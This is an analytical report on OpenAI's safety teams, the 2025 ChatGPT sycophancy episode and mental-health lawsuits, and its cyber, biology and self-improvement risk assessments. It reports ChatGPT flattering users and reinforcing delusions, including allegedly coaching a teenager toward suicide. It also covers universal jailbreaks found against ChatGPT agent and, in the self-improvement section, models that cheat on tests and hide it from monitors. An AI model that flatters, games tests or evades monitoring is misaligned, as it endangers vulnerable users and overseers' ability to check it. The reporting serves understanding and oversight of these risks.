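Preparedness was one of several safety teams to lose a leader in 2024. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. It closed the team in May 2024, after the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint about the company's priorities. He also listed preparedness among the subjects that deserved more of its attention. In October OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, a team that advised on whether the company and the world could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human intellect. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*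 reported the closure and the resignation of the team's leader, Miles Brundage. Brundage wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he doubted that OpenAI's leadership would disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He can't have been counting everyone who worked on safety, because Weng's department alone had more than 80 people in November, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*.

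### What the turnover meant

Critics thought OpenAI was letting its safety work weaken. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had once been the only person in a safety role with real power. Another former employee complained that staff couldn't tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept its promises, or who was responsible. Obsolete's *End of an Era* asserted that OpenAI had "effectively deprioritized" Madry's safety duties after moving him. Gizmodo later compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers.

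OpenAI presented the changes as making the arrangement more resilient. Its spokesperson said the Safety Advisory Group's rotating leadership would combine continuity with fresh perspectives. One manager's departure should matter much less if a standing group makes the judgements.

The company's publications during the gap partly support it. The company issued version 2 of the framework about three weeks after Candela left. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that upcoming models would probably reach the High level, and described safeguards that the company had already begun using on o3, which was still below that level. The company was running preparedness tests while models were in training, and the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the plan.

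OpenAI had found that most people skilled at defeating safeguards could not judge whether a biological answer was dangerous, and that most biologists did not know how to defeat safeguards, so it paired the two for its most sophisticated tests. In August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, after deliberately trying to make the model dangerous in the tests that METR reviewed. These efforts are hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had pushed this kind of work aside, at least in biology.

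OpenAI's release decisions give the critics more evidence. On 14 April 2025, three weeks after Candela's departure, the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model. That explanation could not have applied to Deep Research, a tool for long web searches. OpenAI described it as a frontier model in its safety report, known as a system card, which the company published weeks after releasing the tool.

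The vacancy explains neither case very well. Deep Research appeared in February 2025, when Candela was apparently still in charge. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report that spring, which a vacancy at OpenAI doesn't explain. Competition to release models quickly seems a likelier explanation for all three releases.

The Financial Times made a more serious charge in April 2025, reporting that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The spokesperson told Obsolete that this kind of description was not "very fair" and pointed to the new framework. In it, OpenAI explains that it can now improve and release models more often, so it needs automated tests that keep up. Automation could make a short testing period adequate. But the framework also relies on slower "deep dives" to check the automated results, so someone has to be able to insist on a deep dive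 when a release is days away.

An empty post could do the most damage here, and published test results would not reveal it. A head of Preparedness could have taken an unwelcome result to Altman and argued for delay. Without one, that task fell mainly to Agarwal and Heidecke. Agarwal's group could only advise, and because OpenAI did not name its members in the framework, outsiders could not judge how independent they were. Employees could learn somewhat more, since version 2 of the framework lets any of them request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive details.

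The board committee was the strongest check from outside management. But Fortune reported in November 2025 that it had only four members, and a committee that small depends on others for evidence.

In its April 2025 defence, OpenAI mostly discussed governance and said much less about who would direct the technical work, except that several teams were doing it. Eight months later it advertised for one person to lead the "technical strategy and execution" of the framework, and Altman called the job "a critical role at an important time". Either dividing the work had gone less well than OpenAI hoped, or the company no longer thought it would be enough for the models it was about to build.

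## 2025: the mental-health harms Altman called a preview

Engadget quotes Altman as writing in his 27 December post that models' potential effect on mental health "was something we saw a preview of in 2025". By then OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, had estimated how many users showed signs of a mental-health crisis each week, and was facing at least eight lawsuits. There was good evidence that many people were using ChatGPT while in serious distress, but much weaker evidence on whether ChatGPT had caused or deepened that distress.

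### How a chatbot might make someone worse

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Besides flattery, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Most people find this irritating, but when someone is losing touch with reality, agreement can reinforce a false belief, which the person then brings back in a more elaborate form.

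OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically writes that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play and subtly strengthen the belief by asking curious questions, whereas a friend would probably notice the lack of sleep.

The danger may grow as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a person first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. One likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a plan or delusion that fills hundreds of messages strongly influences the next one. A single-question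 test would miss this kind of failure.

Emotional reliance on ChatGPT could make the other problems worse, because someone who has withdrawn from family and friends has fewer people around to contradict a delusion or notice a crisis. OpenAI is concerned about people who become attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Users may become reliant without intending to. Ryan McBain, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots occupy a "gray zone" between treatment, advice and companionship, and that harmless conversations can go in various directions.

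OpenAI staff had worried about such effects for years. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes an internal debate that began in 2020 over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions. Some Replika users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to use the technology as they wished. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the newspaper that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

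### The update withdrawn in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version was too sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault arose in a stage of training where OpenAI has the model write answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added another signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes made at the same time, had weakened the main signal that kept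 sycophancy in check.

The update then passed OpenAI's checks. Results from the automated behaviour tests were generally good, but none of these tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people liked the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return daily. The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured user approval, which had helped to cause the problem.

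OpenAI released the update despite warnings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call". Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Withdrawing the April update did not end the problem. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, a group that included the restored one. In March, before the April update, Altman and other leaders had also received a wave of strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The April update was live for only days, so it can't account for crises that began earlier or continued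 for months.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI could make ChatGPT much more sycophantic through its training choices without intending to. It doesn't show how many people the change harmed, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies of emotional use

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice for ChatGPT so lifelike that some outside testers told it they would miss it. The company's safety researchers then worked with a group at the MIT Media Lab to study how people used ChatGPT emotionally. They published two papers in spring 2025, and Sandhini Agarwal, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, co-wrote both.

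In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, so nobody had to read them. Each classifier was a language model answering a narrow question, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature. Most classifiers rarely flagged conversations from most of these users, but they flagged more than half of the conversations from a small group. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority regarded ChatGPT as a friend.

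These results suggest that an average over all users would hide the people most likely to come to harm. They measure frequency, so they can't show why some people used ChatGPT so emotionally. Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information to tell whether the cause was the model's behaviour or something else, such as an event in the user's life.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial in which participants were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and randomly assigned each to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Of these, 981 completed the study, about 109 in each of the nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent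 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. The link was modest. For example, the correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change. The assigned formats mattered much less. In the March 2025 version, voice had slightly better results than text at equal amounts of use, but the advantage faded among heavier users. A revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

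The researchers randomised only the format and the topic. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or people who were becoming lonely used ChatGPT more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but because every group used ChatGPT, the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of the holidays or the season.

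The trial also had few, if any, participants like the people in the most serious reported cases. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas some people in crisis had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The researchers collected their data in autumn 2024, before the sycophantic updates of the following spring. The trial is therefore weak evidence either way on whether ChatGPT harms people.

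The studies produced one practical idea, to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI considered the research too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not act on the idea until months later.

### How many users showed signs of crisis

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI released *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave its first published estimates, as percentages, of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cited them alongside the total of 800 million weekly users that Altman had recently given, which the table also uses.

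| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

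Psychosis changes how a person thinks and perceives the world, and can include delusions. Mania can bring grandiose ideas, more energy and less need for sleep, according to health services quoted by the Australian Psychological Society. OpenAI counted possible signs of these conditions in text, which are much weaker evidence than a diagnosis. The three rows add up to almost 3 million people, but the true total is lower because some users show more than one sign.

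OpenAI warned that the estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. The signs are hard to measure mainly because they are so rare that even a very accurate detector can flag more people wrongly than correctly.

Suppose 0.07% of users are affected, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (these error rates are invented). Among a million users, it would correctly flag 700 people and wrongly flag 999, so only 41% of those flagged would be affected. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.17%, more than twice the real one. Among 800 million users, the same detector would produce 560,000 correct flags and about 799,000 false ones.

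A less sensitive detector could also overcount. If it found only 350 of the 700 affected people and made the same number of false flags, the estimated rate would still be about 0.13%. Analysts can correct for such errors if they know how common they are, for example by having clinicians check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations.

OpenAI made the same general point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. To find a useful share of the real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. It published no error rates with its estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether 560,000 is too high or too low.

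Some mental-health professionals thought OpenAI might be understating the risk. They told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. If ChatGPT's users resembled the population as a whole, that would be 40 million to 120 million people. The figure covers everyone who may be more susceptible, whether or not they were harmed, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate.

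Even a perfect count would not show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in every large population, as OpenAI noted, and some people may seek out a chatbot because they are already unwell. It would help to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or to compare rates before and after a change to the model. But OpenAI made its estimates after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, so they don't cover the spring, when the sycophantic versions were in use.

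### Reported crises and lawsuits

The most direct evidence about cause comes from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental-health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and it told a young mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension.

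Reporters find such cases through relatives, lawyers, or users who come forward, so the number of reported cases can't be used to calculate how common they are, and many others may have gone unnoticed. Conversations in which ChatGPT agrees with a delusion and encourages it make it more plausible that the chatbot contributed, but they don't establish what would have happened without it. In August 2025, as posts about "AI psychosis" spread on social media, mental-health experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) that the stories were troubling but anecdotal, and that they wanted more research.

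The lawsuits make stronger claims. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Another family had brought a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI the previous autumn. The judge in that case allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output.

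Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's count is hard to interpret by itself, because it may include replies that urged him to seek help. OpenAI's own systems also reportedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, which seems more damaging. If they did, software was labelling dangerous messages while, according to the New York Times, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation.

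OpenAI expressed sympathy to the family but denied responsibility. In its reply to the court, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had at least partly caused or contributed to the harm, and that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats, and that the full record included difficult facts about his mental health and circumstances. The company submitted the transcripts under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

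The argument about context is reasonable, since excerpts chosen by one side are poor evidence about a conversation that lasted months. The argument about misuse is less convincing, because OpenAI could hardly treat a distressed teenager's messages as an unforeseeable use. It had acknowledged in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and in August that its safeguards could fail in long conversations.

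Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November, concerning six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that the suits allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

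Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario and one of the November plaintiffs, survived. He alleges that he used ChatGPT as an ordinary tool for more than two years before it changed without warning and drew him into delusions, although he had no history of mental illness. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so the change he describes can't have come much before the start of 2025, which fits the period of the sycophantic updates. If the records support him, his case would be better evidence of cause than most, because it would show the same person before and after the chatbot's behaviour changed. His crisis could still have begun then for other reasons. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths or breakdowns.

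### What OpenAI changed during 2025

After the April withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat serious faults in model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. On 4 August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which its researchers had suggested months before. The company also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that month it made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default.

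A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out further plans. ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which in OpenAI's tests follow safety rules more consistently. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI introduced these controls in September (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). In October, OpenAI (2025) described a system it was building to predict whether a user was under 18 and, if so, apply stronger protections automatically.

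OpenAI also sought outside advice. It formed an eight-person council on well-being and, in early December, announced grants for research on AI and mental health, Rogelberg reported. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the GPT-5 update that OpenAI described alongside its October estimates.

The company reported large improvements from that update. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, automated grading found that 92% of the new version's responses met OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% for the August version. The score rose from 77% to 91% on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to produce bad responses, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

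Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o found smaller gains, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses depending on the subject. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All these tests measured what ChatGPT wrote, and better answers don't necessarily mean that fewer people came to harm.

Outsiders also found GPT-5 safer. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told the New York Times that GPT-5 was better at recognising particular conditions and gave more specific advice, but still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on its own set of difficult long conversations. The two findings could both be true,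 because a model might avoid dangerous answers and still fail to detect that someone was gradually becoming unwell.

In the same October announcement, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. These tests were separate from the Preparedness Framework.

Some users disliked the safer model, GPT-5, because they found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. The Decoder reported that Altman had said during its release that some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than earlier kinds of attachment. In mid-October he announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could now choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

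Commercial pressure pushed the same way. OpenAI said it did not want to hold people's attention, though it tracked whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

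## 2025: hacking, biology and self-improving systems

The mental-health harms came from people using ChatGPT in ordinary ways. The other risks in Altman's post concerned what someone could do with a more capable model, or how such a model could speed up its own development. According to Rogelberg, Altman wanted someone to help equip computer-security defenders without helping attackers, work out "how we release biological capabilities", and "gain confidence in the safety of running systems that can self-improve". These match the three Tracked Categories of the Preparedness Framework. In December 2025, OpenAI was treating its newest models as High only in biology.

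### Cybersecurity

Security specialists score software flaws from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use them and how much damage would follow. On the current versions of the scale, as listed by the US standards agency NIST, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or higher is critical. A typical critical flaw lets a stranger take over a machine through the internet without a password. The High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's framework apply to models rather than individual flaws, so a model could find a critical flaw and still be well below the Critical threshold.

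Finding a software flaw helps both defenders and attackers, but defenders' work is usually slower because attackers can still exploit the flaw on any system where the patch hasn't been installed. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025, acknowledged that defence and attack often draw on the same knowledge. It concluded that neither withholding knowledge nor vetting customers would be enough by itself.

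In the same post OpenAI said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cybersecurity capability, meaning a model could produce working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to their makers, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This was a precaution, since no model had yet reached that level. OpenAI reported that scores on "capture-the-flag" challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, in November.

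In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of text, called the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company gave the model 12 attempts at each professional-level challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge about 72% of the time. The rule is suitable for assessing an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it would overstate a model's chances against an alert security team.

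OpenAI also noted that each of these challenges has a planned route to the flag and doesn't require the model to deceive people, hide its activity or navigate a messy real network. The company therefore ran two other tests. In CVE-Bench, a public set of tasks based on real flaws in web applications, the model had only one attempt at each task. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on the system card, gives the model's score as 80%, up from 53% for GPT-5-Codex, an earlier programming model. In OpenAI's "cyber range", the model had to carry out a whole operation on an undefended simulated network.

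An outside company, Irregular, tested the same model and found no improvement over GPT-5.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, capture-the-flag | 27% | 76% |
| OpenAI, cyber range scenarios scored for both models | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Irregular, easy challenges | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Irregular, medium challenges | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Irregular, hard challenges | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

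The most likely explanation is compaction, a feature that lets the model condense its earlier work and continue when a task exceeds the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI credited compaction with much of the gain and let the model use it fully, whereas Irregular had too little time to experiment with it extensively. If so, the model had mainly become more persistent, and Irregular's result understates the danger, because a real attacker would have had time to experiment. Irregular's sample was also small, with 41 challenges and only three fewer solved.

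The Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating in November. OpenAI explained that the model made too many mistakes for large-scale attacks, where even occasional errors could give an attacker away. The group also asked for harder tests. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* made a similar complaint about OpenAI's statement that a model could excel at all three tests without being High. If that is true, the tests can't identify a High model, and the decision depends on the group's judgement. OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". On 18 December, nine days before Altman's post, it released GPT-5.2-Codex, which made another large jump on the capture-the-flag test, but OpenAI still judged it to be below High.

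Evidence came from practical use as well as test scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to study a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The model failed at first when he simply asked it to analyse the flaw. He then guided it through a security researcher's usual steps, and within a week the work had uncovered other, unreported flaws. He disclosed them privately so that the React team could fix them.

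React (2025) rated the most serious flaws it announced that day at 7.5 (high) and rated one that could expose a website's source code as medium. So OpenAI's own example did not involve discovering a critical vulnerability by the usual scale, although Altman wrote that models were beginning to find them. He may have been using "critical" loosely or known of cases that OpenAI had not published.

A case from Google fits his wording better. In July, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that the company's Big Sleep agent had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a very common database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Google believed they were about to use it. Walker thought this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped such an attempt. However, SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation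 of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to give technical details, so outsiders couldn't tell how much Google's security analysts had told the agent in advance or how the company knew an attack was coming.

In both cases AI helped find a real flaw in widely used software, but human specialists chose where to look or supplied leads. The 2025 evidence now looks like an early stage of a rapid change. Eight weeks after the December warning, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. Seven months after that, Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported the first Critical rating.

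### Biology

OpenAI applied its High rating earlier in biology, and on less certain evidence. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and work through a long task by itself. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and called the rating precautionary.

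The agent's test results were mixed. On multiple-choice questions about practical problems that laboratory workers learn to solve by experience, it scored above 63%, which only the top fifth of PhD experts reached, but below the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. It scored below the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about finding and correcting errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3.

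Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. It also gave wrong details that could set back a partly trained person by months. A novice would be less able to spot such mistakes, which may be why the experts worried most about resourceful, persistent novices.

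OpenAI justified the High rating by arguing that small improvements add up. Its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and each new one was slightly better. If the company demanded clear proof that a particular model had crossed the threshold, it could find every step too small to matter and still end up with a model far beyond it. Missing a High rating would also be worse than giving one by mistake, because it could mean releasing a dangerous model without enough protection, while a mistaken rating would mean unnecessary safeguards and frustrated biologists.

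With this rating, OpenAI could no longer rely on its models' limitations to keep them safe. For ChatGPT agent it had to show that the safeguards worked, and it used several together:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons, and to give only general answers to questions whose details could serve either medicine or an attack.
- A fast program checked all of the agent's traffic for biological content and passed anything relevant to a second AI model, which decided whether the user could safely see it.
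- Automated systems and human reviewers looked for users trying to create a biological threat, so that OpenAI could ban them and, in extreme cases, inform the police.
- Security controls protected the version without refusals from theft.

On difficult prompts written by specialists, the trained model gave a safe response 88% of the time. In a separate test on hard cases, the second AI model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. If the two safeguards failed independently at these rates, about 2% of difficult requests would get through. The real figure could be higher, because a rewording that gets past one safeguard may also get past the other, or lower, because OpenAI chose hard cases for both tests.

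OpenAI's threat model assumed that an attacker would need to question the agent repeatedly over weeks or months, giving the company time to notice and ban the account, so OpenAI did not rely on blocking every request. The greatest danger was therefore a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of questions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven that worked on early versions of the agent, using internal information that an attacker would not have. OpenAI fixed all seven but accepted that others might exist, and offered selected researchers rewards for finding them.

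OpenAI also compared how well people without biology training answered questions about making two known biological agents with and without ChatGPT agent. They could use search engines either way. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Participants used the product with its safeguards, so the result is some evidence that the safeguards worked but little evidence of what the model could have done without them.

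Releasing biological capabilities, as Altman put it, poses a further problem because vaccine researchers need some of the same detailed answers that the safeguards block. OpenAI was building a "trusted access" programme to give vetted organisations a less restricted version of its models, though still without help on weapons. Safety would then depend partly on those organisations' own security.

The precautionary rating has since become routine, and OpenAI still treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as High in biology in August 2026. The next month, Kahn reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw a growing risk of AI helping to engineer pathogens.

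### AI self-improvement

OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement as a danger, but the company was also working towards it. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He acknowledged that OpenAI might fail completely. The Decoder reported from Pachocki's presentation that the intern was meant to speed up human researchers considerably, while the later system would run research projects independently.

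OpenAI's models were still some way from either goal. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved on earlier models in the company's self-improvement tests but did not reach the High threshold. In one test, it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on programming tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

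METR was checking for a model that could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or survive and gather resources without human help. It thought further development was unlikely to produce either kind of model within six months, unless progress broke sharply from its trend. The concern in Altman's post was therefore mostly about systems OpenAI intended to build.

Gaining confidence in self-improving systems is harder than testing a finished product. Suppose a model designs part of its successor's training, writes the code and checks the results. If it tends to cheat on tests, it could pass that tendency on while making the successor better at hiding it. The successor might then help build another model before anyone had finished examining the successor itself. OpenAI would need evidence of how the model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being monitored, and a reliable way to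 stop the process.

A later advertisement from OpenAI's Preparedness team, for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, illustrates the work involved. "Recursive" means that each generation of AI helps to build the next. Researchers would find methods of oversight that still work when the model is more capable than the people supervising it. They would use automated audits to search large amounts of activity for rare but serious misbehaviour, and track how much of the technical staff's work AI could do. They would use this evidence to maintain a safety case and look for gaps in it.

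The monitoring also needs testing. If a monitor finds no misbehaviour, the model may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing the problem. Researchers can tell these apart by training a model to misbehave and measuring how often the monitor catches it, an experiment included in the advertisement. This assumes that a model which misbehaves without being trained to would do so in a similar way. The advertisement also mentions preparing for the possible loss of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes as it works.

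Altman asked for more than the framework required at the High level. The security controls required at that level would help prevent theft of the model but would not show that OpenAI could safely let it improve its successors. In late 2025 OpenAI suggested that the field might have to decide whether to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. A head of Preparedness could supply evidence for that decision but could not make it for OpenAI or its rivals.

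The goals now look less speculative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, the company had reached the intern goal on time, with a system able to do some research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of human labour. OpenAI had counted how long the agents ran, which could include a good deal of wasted effort, although Kahn described the figure as three days of research output. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention.

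Three days later, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. OpenAI had made less progress towards the confidence that Altman wanted. It admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

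## December 2025 and January 2026: the advertisement, Altman's post and the reaction

The vacancy had been online for more than a week when Altman publicised it on Saturday 27 December 2025. One job board dates OpenAI's listing to 18 December. Another site showed it as four days old on 23 December, which would date it to the 19th, but job boards can pick up a listing a day late. Several news sites covered Altman's post on Monday 29 December. OpenAI had written the duties before he posted, though people who first heard of the job from him could easily have taken it as a response to the challenges he named.

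### The advertised job

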